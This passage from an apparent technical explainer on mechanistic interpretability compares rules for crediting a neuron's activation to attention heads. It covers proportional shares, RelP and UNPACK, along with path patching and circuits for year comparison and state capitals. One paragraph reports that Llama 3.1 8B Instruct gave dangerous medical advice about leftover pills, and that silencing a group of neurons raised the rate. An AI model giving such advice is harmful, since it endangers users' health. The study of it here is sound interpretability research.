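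Shortening the prompts could also hide a head that carries information from far back in the text, even one that supplies as much as a fifth of the neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real concern. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages of up to 128 tokens that activated each neuron most strongly, and attributed each activation to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Next-token neurons are mostly in late layers, so the shortened prompts may favour heads that respond to nearby phrases. This would fit the examples, nearly all of which involve a few adjacent words.

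### Later approaches

One later method, from Arora and colleagues, attributes a neuron's activation to input tokens instead of heads. It uses gradients, with the attention weights and non-linear functions held at their values for that prompt. The result includes information that reached the neuron through several layers, whereas a head attribution score counts only what the head itself wrote. However, the method doesn't identify which heads carried the information from each token.

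Their automated explanations also use numerical scores instead of dividing prompts into active and inactive. One language model writes a description, another uses it to predict each token's score, and the explanation's rating is the correlation between predicted and true scores. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", descriptions of what activates groups of neurons reached an average correlation of 0.774, compared with 0.779 for descriptions written by people. This is a narrow task with a well-understood mechanism, and the descriptions cover groups of related neurons, so the 0.774 isn't comparable with Neo and colleagues' 0.575.

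*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) also focuses on heads, but replaces the dot product with an experiment. In models that process both images and text, it intervenes on one important head at a time, runs the model again and measures how far each neuron's contribution to the answer's probability falls. It then averages these drops, giving more important heads more weight. This measure would include the effect of a constant output that the neuron needs, and any effect a head has on the neuron through intermediate layers. But the method needs a new forward pass for each head, and it ignores neurons whose contribution rises after the intervention, which would include any that the head normally suppresses.

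Neither these alternatives nor the original score explains why a head attended to a particular word. A 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread addresses this for learned features, which it uses in place of neurons. Its method calculates how much each head contributes to the link between an earlier feature and a later one. It also splits the head's attention score into terms for pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. For the "as" neuron, a similar analysis could show whether the head's attention depended on the first "as", the adjective after it, or something else that usually occurs with them.

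## Tracing credit from a head through a neuron to a logit

Combining a neuron's direct logit contribution with its head attribution scores should show how much of the contribution is due to each head. If neurons had no activation function, a head that supplied *p* to the pre-activation would make the neuron write *p* times its output weights **w**, which would add *p* (**w** · **d**) to the logit.

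A neuron applies a non-linear function *g* to the whole pre-activation *z*, so *g* of a sum is not generally the sum of *g* applied to each term. Any division of *g*(*z*) among the heads therefore depends on a convention, and different conventions can give very different results.

### Why the split isn't unique

Neuron 1 in the toy model adds +2 to the logit difference A minus B. Its pre-activation of 1 is the sum of +1 from **e**, +2 from **h1**, −1 from **h2** and −1 from the bias, and each unit of activation is worth 2 logits. One could start with the bias alone, add the other terms one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. But the result depends on the order:

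| Order | Credit to **e** | Credit to **h1** | Credit to **h2** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e**, **h1**, **h2** | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| **h1**, **e**, **h2** | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| **h2**, **h1**, **e** | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to +2. In the first row, **e** has already offset the bias, so everything **h1** supplies raises the activation. In the last row, **h1** only raises the pre-activation from −2 to 0, and **e** is credited with switching the neuron on.

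Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, which credits **h1** with +2, **e** with +1 and **h2** with −1. But a late neuron in GPT-2 small has more than 100 heads upstream, too many to try every order, so researchers mostly use rules that need only one forward pass.

### Proportional shares

The simplest rule gives each term the same share of the neuron's contribution as it has of the pre-activation:

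credit = neuron's contribution × *p* / *z*

In the toy model, **h1** contributed +2 to a pre-activation of 1, so it gets a credit of +4, twice the neuron's own contribution. The embedding **e** gets +2, and **h2** and the bias get −2 each. The rule also accounts for the model's whole output. The overall credit for **h1** is +2.5, which includes its direct contribution of −0.5 and its credit of −1 through neuron 2. The overall credits for **e**, **h2** and the bias are +2, −2 and −2, so the total is +0.5, the difference between the two logits.

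He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use essentially this rule under the name Approximate Direct Contribution. ReLU, GELU and SiLU (a similar function common in newer models) can all be written as *z* times a gate *s*(*z*), which lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU the gate is either 0 or 1. If one holds the gate at its value from the forward pass, the neuron becomes linear and

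credit = *p* × *s*(*z*) × (**w** · **d**)

This equals the proportional share, because *s*(*z*) is *g*(*z*) / *z*, but it avoids dividing by a pre-activation that may be close to zero.

He and colleagues applied the rule to a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They traced credit between learned features instead of from heads to logits. In one example, the rule identified three features representing three moves in a line, which an early MLP layer had used to compute that the middle piece was flipped.

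As a check, they took 180 features in the MLP layers and listed the five largest contributors to each. They then made a second list for each feature by changing one input at a time and rerunning the layer. The average overlap between the lists (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) was 0.68, about the same as when two lists share four of their five entries.

The rule gives odd results when a neuron is barely active. If neuron 1's bias were −1.99, its pre-activation would be 0.01 and it would contribute only 0.02 to A minus B, yet **h1** would still get +4, offset by −3.98 for the bias. If the bias were −2, the neuron would be off and every term's credit would drop to zero.

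A head can raise a token's logit by keeping off a neuron that would have lowered it, but the head gets no credit for this because the inactive neuron's gate is zero. He et al. found a feature whose credit went mainly to constant bias terms, and they suspect the cause is a neuron that works as an "or gate". Suppose a layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if either *a* or *b* is 1. When *a* is 1, the ReLU outputs zero, so all the credit goes to the constant instead of *a*.

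### Gradient times input

Another rule uses the slope of the activation function, *g*′(*z*), in place of the gate:

credit = *p* × *g*′(*z*) × (**w** · **d**)

The slope shows how much the activation would change after a small change in the pre-activation. For an active ReLU neuron the slope and the gate are both 1, so **h1** again gets +4. With GELU the rules differ. If a head supplies +2 to a GELU neuron's pre-activation, its share of the activation is:

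| Pre-activation | Activation | Gate | Slope | Proportional share | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 2.17 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 | −0.17 |

At a pre-activation of −1, the two rules give opposite signs. GELU slopes slightly downwards there, so a small increase in the pre-activation makes the activation more negative.

The credits from gradient times input also don't add up to the activation. At a pre-activation of 1, the credits of all terms sum to 1.08, which is 29% more than the activation. Integrated gradients, an older method, avoids this by averaging the slope as the input grows from a baseline to its actual value. If the stream in the toy model grows from zero, the bias keeps neuron 1 off for the first half, so **h1** gets half of the +4, which happens to match the Shapley value.

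In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a method called RelP, which takes gradients in a simplified copy of the model. The copy produces the same output on the prompt but holds the gates, attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. In this copy, a neuron's slope equals its gate, so gradient times input gives proportional shares. RelP computes every neuron's credit in one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they tested needs ten.

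To divide a neuron's credit among earlier neurons, they use

credit through the connection = (source's effect on the target's activation / target's activation) × target's credit

The same formula works for a head, with the head's output as the source. For **h1** and neuron 1, this gives (2 / 1) × 2 = +4, as before.

### Gated neurons

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons are gated. A neuron's activation is SiLU(*u*) × *v*, where *u* and *v* are two projections of the residual stream. With *s* = sigmoid(*u*) held constant, the activation is *s* × *u* × *v*, which is still a product of two quantities that both depend on the heads.

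If a head supplies *u*ₕ to one reading and *v*ₕ to the other, gradient times input gives it *s* (*u*ₕ*v* + *u**v*ₕ). Added up over all components, this comes to twice the activation, because the rule counts the product once for each reading. Credit that passed through three gated layers would be eight times too large. Arora and colleagues therefore use the "half rule", which divides by two at each such product:

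share of the activation = *s* (*u*ₕ*v* + *u**v*ₕ) / 2

Suppose *u* is 2 and *v* is 3, so the activation is about 5.28. If one head supplies all of *u* and another supplies all of *v*, each gets 2.64. This equal division is a choice, because treating the whole of SiLU(*u*) as a constant would also conserve the total but give all 5.28 to the head that supplied *v*.

The half rule can also miss a head that the neuron depends on. With the same totals, suppose a head supplies +2 to *u* and −3 to *v*, while other components supply +6 to *v*. The two terms cancel, so the head gets no credit, even though without it *u* would be zero and the neuron would be inactive.

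### Shares with a floor

UNPACK, the method Chen and colleagues use to trace credit backwards from a logit, divides credit at each step, and small denominators can make the numbers grow out of control. Their rule therefore puts a floor under the denominator:

credit = neuron's contribution × *p* / *D*

*D* has the same sign as the sum of the supplied terms, and its size is either the size of that sum or 0.8 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whichever is larger. UNPACK leaves out biases. For neuron 1 the remaining terms are +1, +2 and −1, which add up to 2, while their absolute values add up to 4. The floor is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so *D* is 3.2:

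| Term | Supplied to the pre-activation | Proportional share | Share with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | +1 | +2 | +0.625 |
| **h1** | +2 | +4 | +1.25 |
| **h2** | −1 | −2 | −0.625 |
| Bias | −1 | −2 | left out |
| Total | 1 | +2 | +1.25 |

The credit for **h1** is less than a third of its proportional share, and 0.75 of the neuron's contribution goes to nothing at all.

The full method loses more, because it also applies the floor when it divides a layer's contribution among the neurons. The toy MLP layer contributes +1, with +2 from neuron 1 and −1 from neuron 2. The floor there is 2.4, so neuron 1 gets +0.83 and neuron 2 gets −0.42. Passing these amounts back gives **h1** +0.52 through neuron 1 and −0.42 through neuron 2, or about +0.10 in total, compared with +3 under proportional shares.

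Leaving out the bias can even reverse the sign of a head's credit. Suppose a bias of +2 keeps a neuron active while the only head that writes to it supplies −1. The head's term and the denominator are both −1, so UNPACK credits the head with the neuron's whole contribution, although the head reduces the neuron's activation. Proportional shares would give the head negative credit.

Chen and colleagues show that some floor is necessary. They set the embeddings of input tokens to zero in order of credit, to check whether removing high-credit tokens lowers the predicted word's probability faster than removing low-credit ones. Without a floor, UNPACK did no better than chance on 15 prompts. With the multiplier set anywhere from 0.2 to 2, it succeeded on all 15. This supports the ranking of tokens, but it doesn't show that the credit assigned to any particular head is accurate.

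### Tracing credit back to the input

UNPACK begins with the direct logit contribution of each component. For an MLP layer, it divides the contribution among the neurons, then divides each neuron's share among the components that supplied its pre-activation. It repeats the process for each of those components until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

In the first step, the method divides an MLP layer's credit among its neurons according to what each added to the logit. In later steps, it uses the projection of each neuron's output onto the layer's total output. A neuron that wrote exactly what a later head used can therefore get little credit if it makes up only a small part of that total.

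Assigning credit through an attention head requires another convention, because earlier components can affect both what the head moves and where it attends. UNPACK divides a head's credit into equal thirds for the components behind its values, its keys and its queries. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so all the credit goes through the values. The two methods can therefore credit different earlier components for the head's output, even if they assign the head the same contribution to the neuron.

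Comparing UNPACK's results with a known circuit gives some idea of how well it identifies the heads that drive an MLP layer. Michael Hanna and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. They used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another, and found that the layer 8 MLP (counting from 0) relies on six heads.

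Chen and colleagues ranked all 74 components upstream of that MLP by credit on 100 prompts. The six heads had median ranks between 10th and 44th. The embedding and layer-0 components took most of the top places, and without them the six heads ranked between 2nd and 31st out of 60.

Chen and colleagues score a group by its best member, so they report a rank of 2. That is better than chance, since the best of six components picked at random from 60 would rank about 9th on average. But keeping only the ten highest-ranked components would have missed three of the six heads, even with layer 0 removed. Credit and causal effect are different quantities, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the credit is wrong, but it does make the ranking an unreliable substitute for path patching.

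### Credit that doesn't depend on the task

Layer-0 components in GPT-2 small keep their credit on control prompts, which researchers change so that no name repeats. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects duplicate names, received 4.39% of the credit passed to the heads that suppress the repeated name on the original prompts. Its share fell to 0.21% on the controls, while the share for head 11 in layer 0 went from 13.86% to 14.40%.

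Ranking heads by credit on the original prompts alone would make the layer-0 head look three times as important as the duplicate-name head. The greater-than task has no suitable control prompt, so Chen and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for that task.

### Interaction scores for whole layers

UNPACK also gives a simpler measure of how strongly one component feeds an MLP layer. It takes what the component supplies to each neuron in the layer, squares these amounts, adds them up and takes the square root:

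score = √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + ... )

In the toy model, **h1** supplies 2 to neuron 1 and 1 to neuron 2, so its score is √5, or about 2.24. The score has no sign, so the embedding and **h2** both score 1 even though one raises neuron 1's input and the other lowers it. The score also does not depend on whether the neurons are active or which tokens they promote.

Chen and colleagues tested this score on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences to add up each component's scores over all later MLP layers. Then they subtracted the component's output from the input to those MLP layers only, and measured how much worse the model predicted 200 other sentences. Attention heads still received the component's output, so the test isolates its effect through the MLP layers.

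Components with higher scores generally did more damage when cut off. Within a source layer, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the model. A similar test of routes into attention heads gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.86.

These correlations are high partly because of how Chen and colleagues chose the components. To save computing time, they tested five per layer, spread across the range of scores, and components with very different scores are easier to rank than similar ones. They also don't compare the score with a simpler baseline, the length of the component's output. A longer output would usually contribute more to the neurons, and removing it would usually cause a larger change, so length alone might predict much of the damage.

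The test also provides little evidence about the credit rule. Chen and colleagues compute the interaction scores before dividing any credit, so the scores would be the same with a different floor or none. The scores support the claim that a component which supplies a lot to MLP layers tends to matter through them, but not the +1.25 for **h1** or any other split of a particular neuron's contribution.

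### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues used RelP to look for the neurons behind a whole behaviour. Many researchers had instead traced circuits through sparse autoencoder features, because they expected to need far fewer features than neurons.

The main test was subject-verb agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how much the model favours "are" over "is" after "The parents", along with similar choices in longer sentences such as "The athlete that the managers". They ranked neurons by their average credit on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the highest-ranked ones, the circuit, on 40 new pairs. They first left the circuit unchanged and set all other neurons to their average activations. If the circuit is good, the model should still prefer the correct verb. They then set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the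 preference.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The paper's abstract gives the circuit's size as roughly 10². But the circuit doesn't include attention heads, which kept running in full, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features with the same performance. RelP closed the gap. The choice of neuron definition mattered even more. Many earlier comparisons had treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden-unit activations. They attribute this to the activation function, which is applied to each hidden unit separately but not to the entries of the layer's output.

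Neurons alone don't show how information moves through a circuit, so the study also ranked connections among the top 1,000 neurons. The best method counted only direct effects, holding the MLP layers in between constant. With about 100,000 connections, the circuit kept over 80% of the model's preference. That is far too many connections for a person to read through, even though verb agreement is a simple task.

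### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced credit for the answer through chains of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 neurons whose credit was above their threshold. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

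To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers were consistent with the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

Even one neuron could have a large effect. Varying the activation of the "say a capital" neuron with the most credit could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of a set of 50 such questions.

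These experiments show that the 23 neurons can control the answer in the expected way. They are weaker evidence that these neurons explain how the model normally finds the answer, since the researchers chose them by hand and left out most of the 257. Raising activations to several times their normal size may also push the model into states it rarely enters.

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis but grouped neurons automatically, so no one had to choose them by their descriptions. Neurons in a group take their credit from similar input tokens and affect similar answers. Silencing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing a group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Silencing most of the other groups hardly changed the top answers, although all their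 neurons had passed the credit threshold on at least one question.

The same method identified neurons that affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. In this study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave dangerous medical advice in 28% of its responses to a prompt about five leftover pills. Silencing a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this rate to 88%, though about a fifth of the responses were then incoherent. The group seems to steer the model towards safer answers.

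### Information from distant positions

A head, a neuron and a logit at the same position rarely make up the whole path of influence. The *ADAG* results on nearby words showed that neurons beyond the first three layers depend heavily on information that heads have moved from further back in the text.

For each next-token prediction in 100 web documents, Arora and colleagues found the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the correct token's logit. More than half of the time, that neuron was at an earlier position than the one making the prediction, so its direct contribution to the logit was zero.

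In later layers, more than half of a neuron's credit went to the beginning-of-text marker. These figures exclude that marker, so they describe only how the remaining credit is divided between near and distant words.

### Replacing neurons with transcoder features

Some researchers prefer to trace credit through a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many more hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, or feature, is meant to have one recognisable meaning, so that a circuit consists of a few understandable steps instead of many neurons with mixed roles. A team at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, when it first traced the Dallas question in 2025. Arora and colleagues' six groups of neurons match the categories found in that study, although the two studies used different models. Arora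 and colleagues argue for trying neurons first, because transcoders need extra training and only approximate the original layer, which leaves part of its output unexplained. A transcoder also still needs a rule for splitting credit, because its features have non-linear activation functions too.

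## Testing the path by intervention

Credit rules divide up a completed forward pass, so they can't show what the model would have done if a head had written something else. Finding that out takes an experiment, where an "interaction" between a head and a neuron means a causal effect. It is how much the neuron's activation, or a logit that depends on it, changes when a researcher alters what the neuron receives from the head.

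Path patching tests a single connection by altering only that connection. Ablating a head, as Neo and colleagues did, affects every later component, so it cannot isolate a single path. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

### Patching one head into one neuron

For one head and one neuron, the procedure has four steps:

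1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every component's output.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, which has the same length but differs in the information of interest, and record the head's output there, **h′**.
3. Go back to the original prompt and recompute the neuron's pre-activation with **h′** in place of the original output **h**. Every other component keeps its original output, including any between the head and the neuron.
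4. Pass the neuron's new activation on and measure the change in the logits.

With normalisation frozen, and with **r′** as the neuron's input weights after including the gain and centring, step 3 amounts to

new *z* = *z* + **r′** · (**h′** − **h**) / σ

In step 4, one can send the neuron's new output only to the unembedding. The change in the logit is then

[*g*(new *z*) − *g*(*z*)] (**w** · **d**)

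This version needs no further forward pass because steps 1 and 2 already produce every number it uses. Including the responses of later heads and MLP layers requires rerunning the layers after the neuron.

The formula contains the difference between two head attribution scores, so anything the head writes on both prompts cancels. Unlike the scores, the formula also accounts for the activation function. For example, a head can change a neuron's pre-activation from −3 to −2 with almost no effect on the neuron's output.

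### Zero, an average or another prompt

Researchers can also replace the head's output with zero or with its average over many texts. In the toy model, **h1** supplies 2 to neuron 1's pre-activation. Suppose that it supplies 1.5 on average, and 1.8 on a counterfactual prompt that differs by one word. Patching only this connection gives:

| Replacement | Supplied by **h1** | Pre-activation | Activation | Change in A minus B |
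|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Counterfactual | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the head's output with zero measures how much the neuron depends on that output, including any part that never varies. Using the average instead measures how much the neuron depends on what distinguishes this prompt from typical text, and using the counterfactual value measures how much it depends on the one word that changed. Janiak and colleagues used zero when they cut the path in GELU-4L, as did Chen and colleagues when they tested their interaction scores.

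*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) argues for using counterfactuals when searching for circuits. Replacing activations with zeros or averages pushes the model away from its normal activations, so the components that seem to matter may be ones that compensate for the disturbance. A counterfactual uses a realistic but wrong value instead, so only components that distinguish the right value from the wrong one will show an effect.

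The choice may matter less for large groups of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zeros with averages over counterfactual prompts in five models. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for groups of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for groups of neurons. They didn't make this comparison for single connections, where the table suggests the choice could matter more.

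### Direct and total effects in the toy model

In the toy model, **h1** affects the logits directly, through neuron 1 and through neuron 2. The difference A minus B is 0.5 in the original run. Setting **h1** to zero on one path at a time, with both divisors frozen, gives:

| Path removed | A minus B afterwards | Effect of the path |
|---|---|---|
| **h1** to the logits | 1 | −0.5 |
| **h1** to neuron 1 to the logits | −1.5 | +2 |
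| **h1** to neuron 2 to the logits | 1.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | +0.5 |

The split by path shows that the direct and total effects of **h1** have opposite signs because the gain through neuron 1 outweighs the two negative effects.

The three effects add up to the total because the paths meet only at the final sum. The effect through neuron 1 is +2, half the +4 credited to **h1** on the same path under proportional shares. Neuron 1 contributes 2 to the difference, so switching it off can't remove more than that.

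### When effects don't add up

The effects of two components on the same neuron often don't add up. Statisticians use "interaction" in a narrower sense for this, to mean the difference between the effect of changing two things together and the sum of their separate effects. Removing the inputs to neuron 1 singly and in pairs shows how it arises:

| Removed from neuron 1's input | Pre-activation | Change in A minus B | Sum of separate changes |
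|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 0 | −2 | |
| **h1** | −1 | −2 | |
| **h2** | 2 | +2 | |
| **e** and **h1** | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| **h1** and **h2** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **e** and **h2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either **e** or **h1** switches the neuron off, and removing the other as well makes no further difference, so adding their separate effects would count the same 2 logits twice. Adding the effects of **h1** and **h2** would instead underestimate their joint effect, because removing **h2** raises the neuron's output only while **h1** keeps it active. The effects of **e** and **h2** can be added, because the pre-activation stays at or above zero when either or both are removed, and ReLU is linear there.

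The direction of the error follows from ReLU's slope, which never decreases as the input grows. If two components both raise a ReLU neuron's input, removing them together reduces its activation by at most the sum of their separate reductions. If both lower its input, removing them together raises the activation by at least the sum of the separate increases. The "or gate" described earlier is an extreme case of this second case, in which removing either input changes nothing but removing both does.

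A researcher who patches one component at a time would miss both inputs to such a gate. So the claim that a head adds 2 logits through a neuron is incomplete unless the researcher also reports which other inputs were in place.

### How GPT-2 small compares years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching to trace a computation from heads through MLP layers and neurons to the logits. They studied the greater-than task from the previous section, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their score was the total probability of two-digit years after the start year, minus the total probability of the start year and earlier years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 prompts.

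The counterfactual changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, so it no longer helps rule out the years from 02 to 32.

They worked backwards from the logits, patching one component at a time at the final position. Of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 1 in layer 9 (counting from 0) had the largest direct effects. An MLP layer at the final position can't get the start year from earlier in the text by itself, so they next looked for components that act through these MLP layers.

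MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLP layers before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and the layer 9 head, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The test for each layer patched every route by which that layer could pass the information on. For example, the test of a component's effect through MLP 10 patched the route from MLP 10 to the logits and the route through MLP 11 together.

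They also patched each MLP layer's direct and indirect routes separately:

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct route | Drop in performance, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 affects the logits only directly, but MLP 8 mainly produces information that later layers use. Ranking them by direct contribution alone would therefore undervalue MLP 8.

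The heads are an even clearer case. They attend to the start year and write a vector that raises that year's logit more than any other token's, even though the start year is a wrong answer on this task. The MLP layers depend on the heads' output to produce the right answers, so the heads' direct contribution gives a misleading picture of their role, as with **h1** in the toy model.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model with counterfactual inputs everywhere except along the paths they had identified. The score was 72.7%, close to the full model's 81.7%. When they instead gave the counterfactual inputs to the circuit and the original inputs to the rest of the model, the score fell to −36.6%. It is probably negative because the patched circuit favours years soon after 01, most of which come before the real start year.

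The experiments don't fully explain what information the MLP layers use from the heads. The heads' outputs for different start years lie in chronological order along a curve. But removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from them lowered the score only to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues conclude that this ordering may not fully account for the model's ability.

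### Ten neurons out of 3,072

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct effect of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons on the logits. Most had almost no effect, so they examined the ten with the largest effects.

None of the ten neurons can compare years by itself. Each neuron's output weights are fixed, so its pattern of effects on the possible end years has the same shape for every start year, but the correct pattern depends on the start year. One of the ten always promotes later years. Another lowers the logits of all years when the start year is near the end of the century and few correct answers remain.

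Neurons with fixed patterns can together produce a pattern that shifts with the start year. Suppose neuron X lowers the logit of 20 and raises those of 50 and 80, while neuron Y lowers 20 and 50 and raises 80. If X fires when the start year is 30 and Y fires when it is 60, the layer promotes the correct years in both cases.

The top ten neurons' contributions summed to an imperfect version of the greater-than pattern. With the top 100 or 200, the logits rose consistently from the start year to the year after it. So the computation is concentrated in a small part of the layer, though in more than ten neurons.

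Patching the ten neurons together also changed the logits by the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this on the direct route, where only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the neurons. Any non-additivity like that in the toy model would arise earlier, where the outputs of several components combine inside one neuron.

Hanna and colleagues patched heads into whole MLP layers and neurons into the logits, but never a single head into a single neuron. The heads they found mostly feed MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 10 gets most of its information about the start year from those two layers. Head attribution scores for the ten neurons would therefore probably miss much of the heads' influence, because the scores include only each head's direct contribution.

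### What a later pruning method kept

In December 2025, Haider and colleagues recovered a similar circuit with a different method. They gave every attention block, head, MLP layer and neuron a mask between 0 and 1, which mixes its output on the original prompt with its output on the counterfactual. They then trained all the masks at once to match the model's original predictions while setting as many masks as possible to zero.

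For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, this kept 9 of the 144 heads and 6 of the 12 MLP layers. The result resembles Hanna and colleagues' full circuit, which also includes the early components that process the start year before the later heads move it:

| Part of the model | Path patching | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in layer 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Heads in layer 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads in layer 6 | 1 | 2 |
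| Heads in layer 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads in layer 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads in layer 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Early MLP layers | 0 to 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Late MLP layers | 8 to 11 | 8 to 11 |

Haider and colleagues report how many heads survived in each layer but not which ones, so some of the matching counts could refer to different heads. The agreement on the late MLP layers is stronger evidence, since pruning removed every MLP layer between 2 and 7.

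In MLP 10, pruning kept 619 hidden neurons, about a fifth of the layer. This is compatible with the earlier finding that ten neurons roughly reproduce the pattern, because the pruned model also had to match the full model's predictions closely and preserve what MLP 10 passes to MLP 11. The pruned circuit gave the right preference on 99.2% of test prompts, but this measure only requires that years over a decade after the start year get more probability than years over a decade before it.

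The method shows which components the model needs for the task but not which of them exchange information, so it supports Hanna and colleagues' list of components more strongly than their account of how the heads feed the MLP layers.

### Neurons that switch off heads

Neurons can also control later heads. Neuron 3594 in a GPT-2 medium model, described earlier, makes a head attend to the beginning-of-text marker, where there is almost nothing for it to copy. Gurnee and colleagues found this neuron with a score computed for every pair of a neuron and a later head:

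score = **ŵ** · (**W**ᵀ **k**)

Here **ŵ** is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, **W** is the matrix that produces the head's query, and **k** is the head's key vector for the marker. The key is the same on every prompt, so one can compute the score in advance. A positive score means that when the neuron fires, the head's query matches the marker's key better, which draws attention away from the other tokens.

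Suppose the head gives 50% of its attention to the marker, and the neuron raises this to 90%. The share left for all other tokens falls from 50% to 10%. If the marker's vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a fifth of its size. Its direction stays nearly the same because the other tokens keep their relative weights.

Gurnee and colleagues give five more examples of neurons that raise or lower a head's attention to the marker. An early neuron can therefore determine how strongly a head drives a later neuron without writing anything along the later neuron's input direction. A head attribution score for the later neuron would include the head's weaker output but not show what weakened it.

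### How specific is a connection?

A patch may show that a head affects an MLP layer on one task, but the connection may not be specific to that task. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for comparing years also handles prompts about price ranges. It also operates when the prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year the war started, so GPT-2 small wrongly predicts later years. The circuit seems to respond to a type of context, whether or not a larger number is correct.

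Li and Subramani studied this question more broadly, using six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they ranked components by their estimated effect and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then tested whether setting a circuit's outputs to zero reduced performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

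They found a trade-off between how consistent a circuit was across prompts and how specific it was to its task. When the units were heads and whole MLP layers, between 91% and 100% of a typical prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B belonged to the common set. But these circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Averaged over five models, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

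With individual neurons as the units, this difference rose to 29.4 points, but on average only 9.4% of a prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B belonged to the common set. Neuron circuits are therefore much more specific to a task, but the neurons that matter often change from one prompt to the next.

MLP layers made up most of the core shared by different tasks' circuits, while heads appeared mainly in the parts belonging to one task. This is partly because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, compared with 208 heads, so two circuits that both contain many MLP layers must overlap. The parts outside the core did not always have task-specific effects. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing them lowered performance by about 83 points on addition and 18 on other tasks, but the gap was much smaller for the multiple-choice tasks.

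When a head is found to feed MLP 8, the MLP's involvement may therefore reveal little about the task, because many tasks probably depend on that layer. Naming the neurons makes the finding more specific, but one then needs to check that it holds across prompts. Li and Subramani removed components rather than connections, so their experiments would not detect a connection between two general-purpose components that mattered for only one task.

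Averaging over prompts can also hide the most relevant units. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with learned features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features common to most indirect-object prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

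### Choice of counterfactual

A patch can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. The original and counterfactual prompts in the greater-than task both mention a war and end with "to the year 17". A head that detects that a two-digit year should come next would write nearly the same vector on both, so patching would show no effect even if the prediction depended on it.

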